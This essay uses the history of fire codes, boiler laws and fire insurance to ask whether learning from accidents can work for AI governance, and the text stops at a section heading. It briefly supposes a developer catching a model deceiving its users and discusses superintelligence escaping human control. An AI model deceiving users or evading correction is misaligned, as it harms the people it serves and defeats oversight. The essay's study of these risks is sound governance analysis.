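# Learning from accidents: what the history of fire safety can and cannot teach AI governance

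## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Fire safety is a familiar example of societies making a hazard less deadly by learning from their own disasters. Until about the start of the twentieth century, fires fairly regularly destroyed large parts of cities. *No silver bullet*, Jason Crawford's essay on the history of fire for The Roots of Progress, lists more than two dozen such fires, from Rome in AD 64 to Tokyo in 1923, and the list is far from complete. Fires on that scale have since become rare. The question is whether the same kind of learning can work for AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence.

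Learning from accidents worked for fire partly because someone always survived to do the learning. Even after the worst city fires, survivors could see which walls had held and build differently. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* that people mishandled fire many times and then came up with extinguishers, exits, alarms and fire departments, but that with a powerful enough technology a single accident could outweigh all the benefits. He worries most about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which might pursue goals its makers never intended and leave nobody able to stop it. The economist Robin Hanson (2017) quotes Tegmark's passage on fire in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, but was not persuaded. He saw no general trend towards needing more prevention in advance, and he thought that excessive regulation of that kind had arguably killed nuclear power. Acting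 before the first accident can do harm too, which is easy to overlook when the accident could end the world.

### The accident-learning loop

Fire safety improved through a fairly simple process, which we can call the accident-learning loop. A failure happens and somebody notices it. Investigators find out why it happened, an authority turns their finding into a rule, and someone enforces the rule. If every step goes well, the same failure becomes rarer.

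The fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York, which killed 146 people in March 1911, led to every stage of the loop. Detection took no effort, since the factory stood in a busy part of Manhattan and crowds watched it burn. Investigators learned that a locked door had blocked one of the ways out, and the state set up a commission to examine conditions in other factories too. The rules that followed from this fire and from the Iroquois Theatre fire of 1903 now seem obvious: exits must be able to empty the whole building, and doors must stay unlocked and open outwards, in case a crowd presses against them. Building and safety codes contain these rules. A code is a written set of technical requirements, often drafted privately and then made binding by a government, and inspectors check buildings against it. Fire today kills far fewer people. It is harder to say how much of that decline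 is due to the loop, because Crawford also points to better pumps, hydrants, telephones and the replacement of open flames by electric light, and some of those would have arrived without any investigation.

Accidents do not automatically lead to corrections. On 8 January 2002, a woman died in an operating room at St. Raphael Hospital in Connecticut because she received nitrous oxide instead of oxygen. Three days later, another woman died in the same room from the same error. In *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, the nuclear-safety consultant William Corcoran (2004) expresses this as an equation in which the next accident equals the last accident plus nothing plus time. The first death was visible and its cause was not mysterious, but nobody corrected the problem before the next patient was treated there.

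### Survivable and irretrievable failures

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster or cope with it, however terrible it is. Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable. A terminal disaster annihilates its victims or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is both global and terminal.

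For learning, the more important distinction is between survivable and irretrievable failures. A survivable failure leaves a society able to study it and try again, while an irretrievable one allows no correction or second attempt. COVID-19 was survivable in this sense, even though *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts its extra deaths at between 15 and 35 million. A failure can also be irretrievable without killing everyone. Bostrom counts permanent enslavement as terminal, and losing the ability to ever switch off or correct an AI system would be irretrievable even if the whole population survived the system's arrival. Whether a failure is survivable also depends on whom we are asking about. The Triangle fire was irretrievable for the people who died in it but survivable for New York, which had to learn from it.

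### Events short of an accident

Societies can learn from precursors before a full disaster happens. A precursor is an event that completes some, but not all, of the steps leading to a serious accident. Relief valves of the kind involved in the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had stuck open before, and Corcoran counts each of those occasions as a precursor. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) treats it as an especially severe precursor, in which one more event would have completed the accident. Corcoran's example is a steam pipe that burst at the Millstone nuclear plant in the 1990s while the workers who might have been standing beside it were at lunch.

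The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes near misses as inexpensive chances to learn what can go wrong, especially for organisations that have never had a major accident. But near misses can be hard to recognise. Before Three Mile Island, few reactor engineers would have believed that operators could misread the symptoms of a stuck valve, so the earlier incidents did not look like steps towards a meltdown. They seem like obvious warnings now partly because, as the report cautions, people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

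Where to set the threshold is a problem too. If it is too high, serious events go unreported; if it is too low, false alarms swamp the people reading the reports. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission settles the matter with arithmetic in its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. When safety equipment has been out of order, its staff calculate how much the fault raised the probability of damage to the reactor core while it lasted:

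increase in risk = P(core damage, given the fault) − P(core damage, without the fault)

The fault is a precursor if the increase is one in a million or more, and a "significant" precursor if it is one in a thousand or more. Calculating the increase requires a model of the plant and the ways it can fail. The National Academy of Engineering cautions that a precise definition of a reportable precursor may be impossible for a new or immature technology, and AI is surely one. A developer who catches a model deceiving its users can call the episode alarming, but nobody can yet calculate how many steps separate it from a catastrophe, or whether it could lead to one.

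The term "warning shot" comes from the AI debate and means a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger in time for people to act on it. Unlike precursors and near misses, which are defined by their place in a chain of causes, a warning shot is defined by what people could learn from it, even if they learn nothing.

### Evidence and impetus

An accident can be useful in two separate ways, which much of the discussion of warning shots does not distinguish. It can provide engineering evidence about causes that nobody would have worked out from theory alone. It can also create political impetus by persuading the public or a government that something must be done. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the importance of such events as political as well as epistemic.

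Many events provide good evidence or create political pressure, but not both. The burst steam pipe at Millstone gave engineers good evidence but did not move voters. The attacks of 11 September 2001 created enormous political pressure, some of which went into toppling the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) gives this second example. Its authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that superintelligence could kill everyone and that governments should halt its development. In their view, COVID-19 fell short on both counts. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, and governments did not ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, although even a small chance that such research had killed millions might have seemed reason enough.

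The two uses also differ in how accurately people must understand the accident. An engineer who blames the wrong component will fix the wrong component. For political purposes, *Warning shots for AI existential risk* observes, people need only perceive that AI caused the harm, whether or not it did. Lawmakers can therefore pass a law with great confidence in response to an accident they understand badly. Some people who want stricter rules for AI refuse to count on the political use at all. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the campaigner Holly Elmore (2025) calls the hope for easy support after a disaster a fantasy, and an awful thing to hope for.

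### What the loop needs

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) divides accidents into three classes by how often they happen and how much they destroy. Small accidents at work are common enough for a company to track its injury rate. Hotel fires, air crashes and train collisions are rarer and worse, and safety has improved there through analysis of the latest major accident. Accidents such as nuclear meltdowns must be so rare that engineers cannot use past ones to guide the design, and have to rely on predictive models and several independent protective systems. The accident-learning loop known from fire safety belongs to the second class.

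Learning from accidents seems to require failures that are frequent, visible, traceable to a cause, limited in the harm they do, and similar to future failures.

Frequency matters because one accident seldom shows whether a general weakness or bad luck caused it. Precursors can partly make up for a shortage of accidents. Corcoran's rule of thumb, which he admits is anecdotal, is that events become about ten times more common with each step down in severity. But precursors are useful substitutes only if small and large events share causes. Corcoran thinks they generally do, based on experience with industrial plants.

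A building fire is visible to anyone. Rasmussen points out that when one layer of protection fails in a system with several, there is no immediate effect because the others hold, so the defences can decay for years unnoticed. AI failures can be even harder to see. Subtly bad advice from a model gives no obvious sign that anything is wrong, and a company whose model has helped a criminal may prefer not to disclose it.

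The comparison with AI is most contentious over attribution. In January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a silver-plated wire with worn insulation, near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon did so. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which they say respond to strange behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour mostly goes away, without ever learning what caused it. Developers produce a model by training it on data rather than by assembling parts they understand.

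Investigators can learn from an AI incident without being able to read the model's internal workings, just as people could learn that locked factory doors kill people in fires without knowing the chemistry of combustion. They can rerun the incident, changing one condition at a time to see what makes a difference. What they learn may be enough for a useful rule, but it is a weaker guide to how a new model will behave in untested circumstances.

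Learning from accidents requires that their harm be bounded, and irretrievable failures by definition don't meet this condition. Bostrom concludes that we can't approach existential risks by trial and error, because nobody could learn from the error.

The remaining condition is similarity, which fire meets about as well as any hazard could. Wood burns today as it did in 1666, so a lesson about party walls stays useful for centuries. Rasmussen noted that American regulators typically took six to ten years to develop adequate detailed requirements, and that technology in many industries was already changing too fast for this. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, changes within months. A rule based on one model's failures could take effect long after the developer had withdrawn the model, and would then help only if later models failed in the same way.

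AI poses many different hazards, which meet these conditions to different degrees. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is frequent and limited in its effects, much like the injuries a factory records. A cyberattack on a power grid, carried out with AI, is more like a hotel fire. Loss of control over a superintelligence would not meet the condition of bounded harm, and quite possibly not several of the others. A single strategy is unlikely to suit all of these hazards.

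### Two positions

Some people expect AI to become safe gradually, as buildings did. Crawford argues for accepting every measure that adds some security, because in the history of fire many partial measures together achieved what no single one could. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues that developers can improve safeguards along with models because models have improved step by step.

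The other camp holds that there will be no second attempt after the decisive failure. Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that we must learn every lesson from systems too weak to kill everyone, and that those lessons must then hold for a system strong enough to do so.

The camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Crawford grants that some disasters may be too catastrophic to learn from, and Yudkowsky does not deny that people can learn something from weaker systems. They disagree about how much of what people learn from failures they survive will still hold for a failure they might not survive.

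## How fires were turned into building and fire codes

Parliament passed the Rebuilding Act in February 1667, five months after the Great Fire of London. The authorities had hanged a French watchmaker, Robert Hubert, who confessed to starting the fire but seems to have reached London only after it began. Parliament could respond without knowing who lit the fire, because it could see that the fire had spread through timber houses along narrow streets. *Fire safety regulation* (Spinardi, 2016) treats the Act's rules as common-sense lessons from a major fire: they regulated the width of roads and required brick or stone in place of wood, with party walls (the walls that adjoining houses share) two bricks thick.

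Very large fires became more common in London after these rules were introduced. *1666 and London's Fire History* (Garrioch, 2016) reports none in the four centuries before 1666 and fifty or more in the two centuries after it. The population was growing quickly, builders put up shoddy houses and went on using timber, and merchants stored new kinds of highly flammable goods along the river. The 1667 Act also applied only to the City, while much of the growth was outside it. Fire hazards change with what people build and store, so a rule based on one fire can fail to address the causes of later ones.

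### Baltimore and the hose couplings

The Baltimore fire of February 1904 burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. Engine companies from Washington arrived by train within a few hours, but their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. Seck and Evans explain in *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (2004) that manufacturers patented their own connections to protect themselves from competition, so neighbouring cities often had incompatible equipment. A 1904 survey found about 600 sizes and variations of coupling across the country.

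Fire chiefs had known about the problem for thirty years. The Bureau of Standards' *National Standard Hose Couplings and Fittings for Public Fire Service* (1914) traces the campaign for a common coupling to the Boston fire of 1872. In 1873, at the chiefs' first national convention, the chief from Cleveland proposed a universal coupling. In 1875 the chiefs recommended eight threads to the inch. Three years later they noted that this had not been carried out because people considered it impracticable, and in 1879 they recommended six threads instead. In 1891 they chose seven and a half. The chiefs could agree on these standards easily because their association had no power to make cities buy equipment that met them.

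After the Baltimore fire, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that writes fire standards, settled in 1905 on a standard coupling with seven and a half threads. The Bureau's engineers thought six would be stronger, but most cities used seven, seven and a half or eight, and the compromise let them convert more than 70% of existing couplings at small expense. But by 1914 only 287 of some 8,000 cities and towns had conforming equipment, and by 1924 only 700 did. Some did not switch until they had a major fire of their own.

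In 1991 a fire in the hills above Oakland, California, killed 25 people, and engines with standard couplings again could not connect to the local hydrants. Seck and Evans found in 2004 that 18 of the 48 largest American cities had hydrants that fully met the 1905 standard. Cleveland, whose hose connections still had eight threads to the inch, was not one of them.

About 40 of the 48 cities had at least the standard hose connection, and fire engines commonly carry adaptors, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Still, cities were very slow to act on a lesson that nobody disputed. Each city had to pay for its own new couplings, but the benefit went largely to its neighbours. The city itself gained only on the rare day when a fire was too big for its own engines.

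### Exits and doors

On 30 December 1903, a spark from a stage light set fire to the scenery at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, which had opened five weeks earlier and was advertised as "absolutely fireproof". The building survived fairly well, but about 600 of the roughly 1,800 people in the audience died. Smithsonian magazine's *The Iroquois Theater Disaster Killed Hundreds and Changed Fire Safety Forever* describes curtains that hid the exits, locked gates that trapped people on the upper levels, and a safety curtain that snagged on its way down.

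The engineer John Freeman inspected the Iroquois Theatre before anyone had moved the wreckage. His *On the Safeguarding of Life in Theaters* (Freeman, 1906) reports that most of the victims suffocated within about five minutes of the first flame. Actors escaping through a rear door let in a rush of air, which drove smoke from the stage into the top of the auditorium. About 70% of the people in the gallery died, while nearly everyone on the main floor got out. Freeman found much the same sequence in theatre fires in Brooklyn in 1876, Vienna in 1881 and Exeter in 1887. He thought a smoke vent an eighth or a tenth the area of the stage would probably have prevented the suffocation if it had opened at once, but the vents at the Iroquois were blocked.

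Chicago closed its theatres within days, and within weeks the city council passed an ordinance on aisles, exits, alarms, roof vents and audience size. Illuminated exit signs and the "panic bar", which opens a locked door when people push against it, owe much to this fire. The law had already required automatic sprinklers over stages, but Freeman reports that no theatre had installed any. After the fire, the council removed this requirement because managers said that sprinklers would do no good and might cause a panic by going off too early. Freeman estimated that fewer than one theatre in ten had a good automatic vent at the end of 1905. Chicago seems to have learned less readily about smoke than about exits, because people needed an engineer to explain smoke to them.

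New York's response to the Triangle fire of 1911 was more thorough. Two of the most powerful men in the legislature, Robert Wagner and Al Smith, led the state's Factory Investigating Commission, which began about three months after the fire. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*, it heard 472 witnesses and its staff investigated 3,385 workplaces. Its work led to twenty laws. The first item on the commission's list for 1912, reprinted in Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020), was the registration of factories, since inspectors had to know a factory existed before they could visit it.

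One of the state's new rules allowed a new factory to have 14 people on each floor for every 22 inches of stair width. The limit was meant to ensure that everyone in the building could fit inside the stairwell even if nobody on the stairs could move. For each 22 inches or so of width, one person could stand on every other step, so about 14 people fit between one floor and the next. A 44-inch staircase therefore allowed 28 workers per floor, and sprinklers raised the limit by half. Inspectors could enforce the rule by measuring the stairs and counting the workers, without knowing how fires spread.

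Employers called the new laws costly and impractical, and in 1915 their allies in the legislature passed several bills to weaken them. The governor vetoed all but one.

### How private drafts became law

Private organisations did much of the detailed drafting of codes in the United States. People from the insurance industry founded the NFPA on 6 November 1896 because installers were fitting sprinklers inconsistently. Electrical rules were inconsistent too, with five competing safety standards in the country by the end of 1895, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Growth, challenges, and milestones* (2024). A joint conference of national organisations wrote a single draft and sent it to more than 1,200 interested parties in the United States and Europe. By PASS National's account, their comments led to debate and changes, and the insurers' national board then adopted the result in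 place of its own rules. This was the National Electrical Code of 1897, which the NFPA took over in 1911.

A legislature or city council can make such a code binding by passing a law that requires buildings to comply with a named edition, or a regulator can copy the text into its own rules, as the federal workplace-safety agency later did. This lets specialists write the technical detail and revise it without waiting for a disaster. It also gives a great deal of influence to the industries whose members write the code, and a government that fails to adopt new editions keeps enforcing old ones.

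The NFPA set up a Committee on Safety to Life in June 1913, two years after the Triangle fire. *Fire Protection History-Part 90* (Schulte, 2012) transcribes the committee's first report, which found that state and city laws on exits were, with very few exceptions, "exceedingly deficient". The report also noted that the association's fire report forms had never included a question about deaths or injuries. This was a serious gap because most deaths occurred in the many small fires that few people heard about. The committee's work became the Building Exits Code only in 1927, sixteen years after Triangle. According to the NFPA, the code's successor, the Life Safety Code, is now used in every state, and 43 have adopted it statewide.

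People did not always follow fire codes. In 1942 a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people, some at locked or hidden exits. According to iDigHardware, a website about door hardware, the NFPA saw few new lessons in the fire because people already knew that locked, blocked and concealed exits were dangerous.

### Tombstone laws in Britain

British governments after the Second World War tended to regulate one type of building at a time, after people had died in it. Critics call the results "tombstone legislation". In *Why red tape saves lives*, the historian Shane Ewen describes four cases.

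| Fire | Deaths | What failed | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastwood Mills, Keighley, 1956 | 8 | Blocked exits; no duty to inspect small factories | Factory Act of 1959: exits, alarms and inspection by fire authorities | 3 years |
| Henderson's department store, Liverpool, 1960 | 11 | Alarm failed; fire doors open; no enclosed staircase | Similar rules for shops, offices and railway premises, 1963 | 3 years |
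| Top Storey nightclub, Bolton, 1961 | 19 | One wooden staircase, above a workshop | Licensing law amended to let fire brigades enforce means of escape | Months |
| Rose and Crown Hotel, Saffron Walden, 1969 | 11 | No working alarm; no doors to stop smoke | Fire Precautions Act 1971, extended to hotels in 1972 | 2 to 3 years |

These delays look short because they leave out the time when officials already knew of the danger. Bolton's fire brigade had visited the nightclub before the fire and judged its means of escape "totally inadequate", but had no power to act. In 1962 a government committee criticised the habit of legislating after disasters, and listed hotels as a high priority and 80,000 blocks of flats as a lower one. Ministers had a draft bill by 1964 but repeatedly postponed it, and it became a priority again only because of the deaths at the Rose and Crown.

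### How much of the improvement came from codes

In the United States, deaths from fire fell from 9.13 per 100,000 people in 1913 to 1.04 in 2018, according to smoothed figures from Babrauskas (2020) in *Fire Safety*. The rate was still 3.4 in 1977, then fell to 1.0 in 2011 and stopped falling, according to Schaenman and Sondik in *Downward Trend in U.S. Fire Death Rate Has Reversed*.

Conflagrations, fires that spread from building to building across a district, are harder to count. Ewen's *The Problem of Fire in Nineteenth Century British Cities* cites a database of English provincial towns that records more than 500 fires destroying at least ten houses between 1500 and 1800. It records only 99 in the nineteenth century, more than four-fifths of them before 1850, although the towns were growing fast. The database is incomplete and omits fires in single buildings, which became more common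 and killed more people.

In England these large fires became much rarer after about 1760, more than a century before electric light and long before modern codes or motorised fire engines, so none of these can have started the decline. The economic historians Frost and Jones attribute it to less flammable building materials and larger plots, which they say resulted much more from rising incomes than from urban planning. In Ewen's summary of the research, fire brigades and water supplies played a secondary role. But the effects of wealth and codes are hard to separate, because rising incomes made brick affordable and the law in places such as London also required it of people who might have preferred something cheaper.

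Electric light removed many open flames, but The Roots of Progress notes that early electrical installations increased the risk of fire because the products and wiring were shoddy. The safety benefit depended partly on standards such as the National Electrical Code.

Most people who die in fires die at home, which is another reason to doubt that codes written after famous disasters explain most of the fall in deaths. In post-war Britain homes accounted for more than three-quarters of fire deaths, and in the late 1960s workplaces accounted for only 3.4%. The tombstone laws covered factories, shops, nightclubs and hotels, so even if they had worked perfectly, they could not have changed the national figures very much. Babrauskas lists building codes as one of many likely causes, along with central heating in place of kerosene heaters, better education, better medical care, smoke detectors and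 less smoking. Babrauskas thinks that no analysis of the statistics can settle how much each contributed.

Narrower comparisons are more favorable to codes. Between 1874 and 1884, badly built hearths, chimneys and fireplaces caused 27.8% of fires in Glasgow but only 9.65% in London, which regulated construction more strictly. The man who compiled these figures was campaigning for tougher rules in Glasgow, and the two cities differed in other ways, but the gap is large and concerns the specific defects that London's rules addressed.

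British hotels provide better evidence. After fire authorities began inspecting and certifying them in the 1970s, hotels had somewhat more fires than in the late 1960s, but fewer people died in them and the fires more often stayed in one room. Fewer cigarettes or safer heaters would have reduced the number of fires, so the doors, alarms and other measures required by the certificates probably explain much of the improvement. Codes seem to have saved many lives in the buildings they covered, but to account for a smaller share of the national decline in fire deaths.

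### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

On 3 July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a fourteen-storey block of flats in south London, spread up the outside through panels beneath the windows. Six people died, three of them children. In March 2013, after the inquest, the coroner wrote to the minister responsible for building regulations. She asked the government to clarify its guidance on how outside walls should resist fire, and to encourage landlords to fit sprinklers in older towers. The minister replied that officials expected to publish new guidance in 2016 or 2017. They had not published it by 14 June 2017, when fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people.

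The Grenfell Tower fire began in a fridge-freezer on the fourth floor and climbed the tower's east face within fifteen minutes. Ewen recounts in *Before Grenfell* that a refurbishment finished the year before had covered the building in panels with a plastic core. Choosing these panels over a less flammable zinc design saved the council almost £300,000.

The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. It found that successive governments had missed many opportunities to deal with combustible cladding since a 1991 fire at Knowsley Heights, a tower block near Liverpool. By 2016 the responsible department knew about the danger and still failed to act. Its officials did not treat the coroner's recommendations after the Lakanal House fire as urgent, and the department was so intent on cutting regulation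 that it delayed or disregarded even matters of life and death. The local council's building-control officers failed to make sure the refurbishment complied with the regulations. The inquiry also condemned manufacturers for manipulating fire tests.

Regulators had also become weaker. By the early 2000s about 80 pieces of legislation dealt with fire safety, according to BSI's *The triumphs and failures of fire regulation*, and a 2005 order replaced much of this by requiring employers and owners to assess their own risks. Ewen argues that the change severely weakened the fire service's power to enforce prevention. Spinardi, writing before Grenfell, worried about a related change in building design. Traditional codes specify the solution, such as a wall that resists fire for sixty minutes, whereas the newer approach lets engineers argue that an unusual design will perform well enough. This allows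 better buildings, but the inspector may know far less than the engineer and must often rely on the industry's own data. Spinardi also pointed out that the fall in fire deaths had made it impossible to argue for spending more on regulators.

Grenfell Tower did not collapse, although firefighters took about sixty hours to put out the fire. Ewen credits structural rules that the government strengthened within a few years of a 1968 gas explosion at Ronan Point, another London tower block. That explosion brought down one corner of the building and killed five people. But Grenfell suffered because the government had not acted on the danger of combustible cladding. The government banned such cladding on new high-rise homes in December 2018, eighteen months after Grenfell and more than nine years after the fire at Lakanal House. It had had much of the evidence it needed for years, but the six deaths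 at Lakanal House had not created enough pressure to act on it.

### Steam boilers

The history of steam boilers suggests that the history of fire safety is fairly typical. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed a law that year requiring inspections, but the law did not define a safe boiler and left local judges to appoint the inspectors. In July 1852 at least seventy people died when the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson River. Thirty-three days later Congress passed a much stricter law that required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers, but enforcement remained local. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which was grossly overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed well over a thousand people. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service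 with broad powers.

Rules for boilers on land developed more like the electrical code. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote its own boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then drafted a national code, first published in 1915, which states gradually adopted.

The first steamboat law was too vague and the second was poorly enforced, and Congress corrected each only after more people died. Fire codes developed in much the same way. If AI regulation does too, surviving one serious accident would not be enough, because the first rules written in response would probably need correcting after later accidents.

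## How insurers priced fire, and whether they can price AI

Governments tended to regulate fire after people died. Insurers had a reason to act sooner, because they would have to pay for the next fire. They can also reduce a hazard without a new law, by charging careful customers less and refusing to insure careless ones. Some researchers hope insurers will do the same for AI while governments are still deciding what to require.

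Insurance can also make people less careful. A factory owner with full cover loses little if the factory burns down, so they have less reason to prevent a fire. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance reduces a risk only if the insurer's efforts to improve safety more than make up for the lost care.

### From claims to sprinklers

Insurers start by pooling their records of losses, since one company sees too few fires in any one kind of building to know what makes such buildings burn. They use the records to draw up a rating schedule, which lists the features that raise or lower a premium. An inspector checks which of them a building has. The owner can earn a discount by fixing the faults the inspector found, and the insurer can refuse to cover an owner who does nothing. Refusal is a serious threat if banks won't lend on an uninsured building.

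Suppose a factory has a 1% chance of a fire each year, and the average fire costs $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, and an insurer that pays out half of its premiums in claims would charge $2,000. If the insurer finds from its records that sprinklers cut the average loss to $40,000, it can lower the premium to $800. The owner will then want sprinklers as long as they cost less than $1,200 a year. This works only if the insurer knows roughly how much sprinklers help and can check that they are installed.

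Ordinary insurers did not always offer such discounts. In the 1830s Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, made it safer against fire and asked for a lower premium, but his insurer refused. In 1835 Allen and other mill owners founded a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and other New England manufacturers later formed more of these "factory mutuals". The mutuals inspected their members' mills, insisted on good protection, and returned premiums they did not need for claims and expenses, so members who helped prevent fires got money back.

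Most other fire insurers were stock companies, which belong to investors. Their agents usually earned a percentage of the premium, so they earned less if a mill became safer and its premium fell. A stock company that paid to make a customer safer could also lose that customer to a rival, which could charge less for the reduced risk without having paid for the improvement.

Stock companies eventually took prevention seriously. Harry Brearley's *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (1916) is an admiring history of their trade association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters. In its early decades the Board mostly discussed rates, commissions and the wording of policies. By 1907 about three-fifths of its spending went to a fire-prevention committee with thirteen field engineers. Yet decades of widespread insurance had not made American cities safe. Fire normally destroyed about $2 of property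 per American each year, against 33 cents per person in six European countries.

### The warning to San Francisco

The National Board sent engineers to survey the fire hazards of whole cities. In the October 1905 report on San Francisco, they wrote that the city had "violated all underwriting traditions and precedents by not burning up". The US Geological Survey summarised the findings in its 1907 study of the 1906 earthquake and fire. Only 2.2% of the buildings in the crowded business district were fireproof, and sprinklers were almost entirely absent. The city had enough water, but faults in the pipes made local failures likely in an emergency. The engineers recommended a separate system of fire mains, with enough valves that a single break would not cut off more than a block or two. They also recommended that the city at least double its staff of four building inspectors.

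Six months later, on 18 April 1906, an earthquake broke the water mains and started fires that burned for more than three days and destroyed about 25,000 buildings.

It would be unfair to blame the city for failing to rebuild its water system in six months, but the danger was already known in 1905. Guardians of the City's *Reminiscences and lessons of the San Francisco Conflagration*, an insurance man's account, says people had feared such a fire for many years. Other cities also paid little attention to their surveys. In 1909 a committee of the National Association of Credit Men complained that officials too often treated the Board's reports with "an indifference akin to contempt".

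The insurers did not fully act on their own warning. They still had enough policies in San Francisco to produce 150,000 claims against 243 companies, for about $220 million. According to Brearley, the fire wiped out all the underwriting profit that American fire insurers had made since 1860 and left them nearly $80 million down, not counting investment income. Their engineers had described the hazard accurately, but the companies had charged too little to cover it.

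Discounts for individual buildings could not have solved the problem, because an owner could install sprinklers but could not lay a new water main or replace the neighbours' wooden houses. The National Board later graded whole towns, using a schedule that dates from 1915. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the schedule's current successor, which scores a community from 0 to 105.5 on its emergency communications, fire department and water supply. Property owners in a town with a better score pay lower premiums, so voters can see a saving from spending on water mains.

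### How much data a price needs

Fire insurers could build detailed schedules because they had so many fires to learn from. In 1906 the National Board counted 90,000 fires in 241 American cities, excluding the San Francisco disaster. Actuaries have a standard way to decide how many claims are enough to calculate an insurance price.

Suppose claims arrive independently and at a steady underlying rate. If an insurer expects n claims in a year, the actual number will vary around n with a standard deviation of about √n. In a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. To have a 90% chance of coming within 5% of the true frequency, the insurer therefore needs

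1.645 × √n ≤ 0.05 × n, which gives n ≥ (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

An insurer with fewer than 1,082 claims can still use them, but must rely partly on another estimate, such as the price of a similar risk. The usual rule gives the insurer's own data a weight of √(n / 1,082), where n is the number of claims, and the other estimate the remaining weight.

| Expected claims | Margin of error, with 90% confidence | Weight on the insurer's own data |
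|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±74% | 7% |
| 50 | ±23% | 21% |
| 271 | ±10% | 50% |
| 1,082 | ±5% | 100% |

An insurer might guess that 1% of its AI customers will make a claim each year, then sell 250 policies and get five claims, a rate of 2%. If it gives the new data a weight of 7%, its estimate rises only from 1% to 1.07%, so its price still depends almost entirely on the original guess. The true rate might well be twice that guess, or the year might have been unlucky. Five claims are too few to tell, since a 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 4.2%.

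If the insurer waited for more data, it would need almost eleven years to collect 1,082 claims, assuming 10,000 policies and a 1% annual claim rate. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with little human oversight. By the time the insurer had enough claims, most would concern systems that nobody used any more.

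The figure of 1,082 claims is also too low, because it accounts only for how often claims happen and not for how much they cost. If the standard deviation of a single loss is three times the average loss, estimating the total cost takes ten times as many claims. The calculation also assumes that claims are independent, but three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could cause a thousand claims at once. An insurer would learn little more from those claims than from a single one about how often such faults occur.

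Trout and colleagues propose to fill the gap with tests. An insurer could run an AI system through thousands of simulated tasks and count the failures, of which there might be more than 1,082 in a day. This would remove most of the statistical error, but running more simulated tasks would not reduce the error that comes from differences between the test and real use.

### When insurance reduces harm

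In December 2025, Cristian Trout set out a theory of when insurance makes people safer. He recommends that governments require AI companies to buy insurance, which would probably benefit his employer, an AI insurance start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). He says that AIUC did not fund the work.

Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance can only improve people's behaviour if something was already making them too careless. A company may be too careless because it can't lose more than it owns. For example, if a company has $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million. A precaution that halved the risk would save the public up to $50 million a year and the company $5 million. If the law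 made the company carry $2 billion of insurance, the same precaution would also cut the fair premium by $10 million. This assumes, as with the sprinklers, that the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution.

Trout finds other causes of carelessness in the AI industry. Companies are racing for market share, rivals can copy safety research that one company paid for, and start-up founders tend to be optimists. A version of the "winner's curse" may make this worse, since the company that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

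He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people who are not customers. Customers can avoid an airline that crashes, but people who live near a chemical plant have no such influence over it. Studies of pollution insurance seem to fit this pattern. Insurance sometimes made companies more careless about small, frequent leaks, or helped only slightly, but it appears to have reduced harm from oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

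The type of insurer also matters. Nearly all of the best-known successes involved mutuals. Trout's explanation, which would have made sense to Zachariah Allen, is that policyholders own the company, so they keep the savings from safety research and can press a careless member because they will share the cost of an accident. Specialist insurers also do well because they employ people who understand the technology, and even scholars who doubt that insurance makes people safer tend to agree that specialists do well.

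Insurers usually approach a new risk by selling a little cover with low limits and waiting to see what claims arrive. This is sensible when losses are small, and it is how they collect the data in the table above. When a risk could bankrupt them, they can't safely wait for claims, so they often refuse to cover it.

### Terrorism and nuclear power

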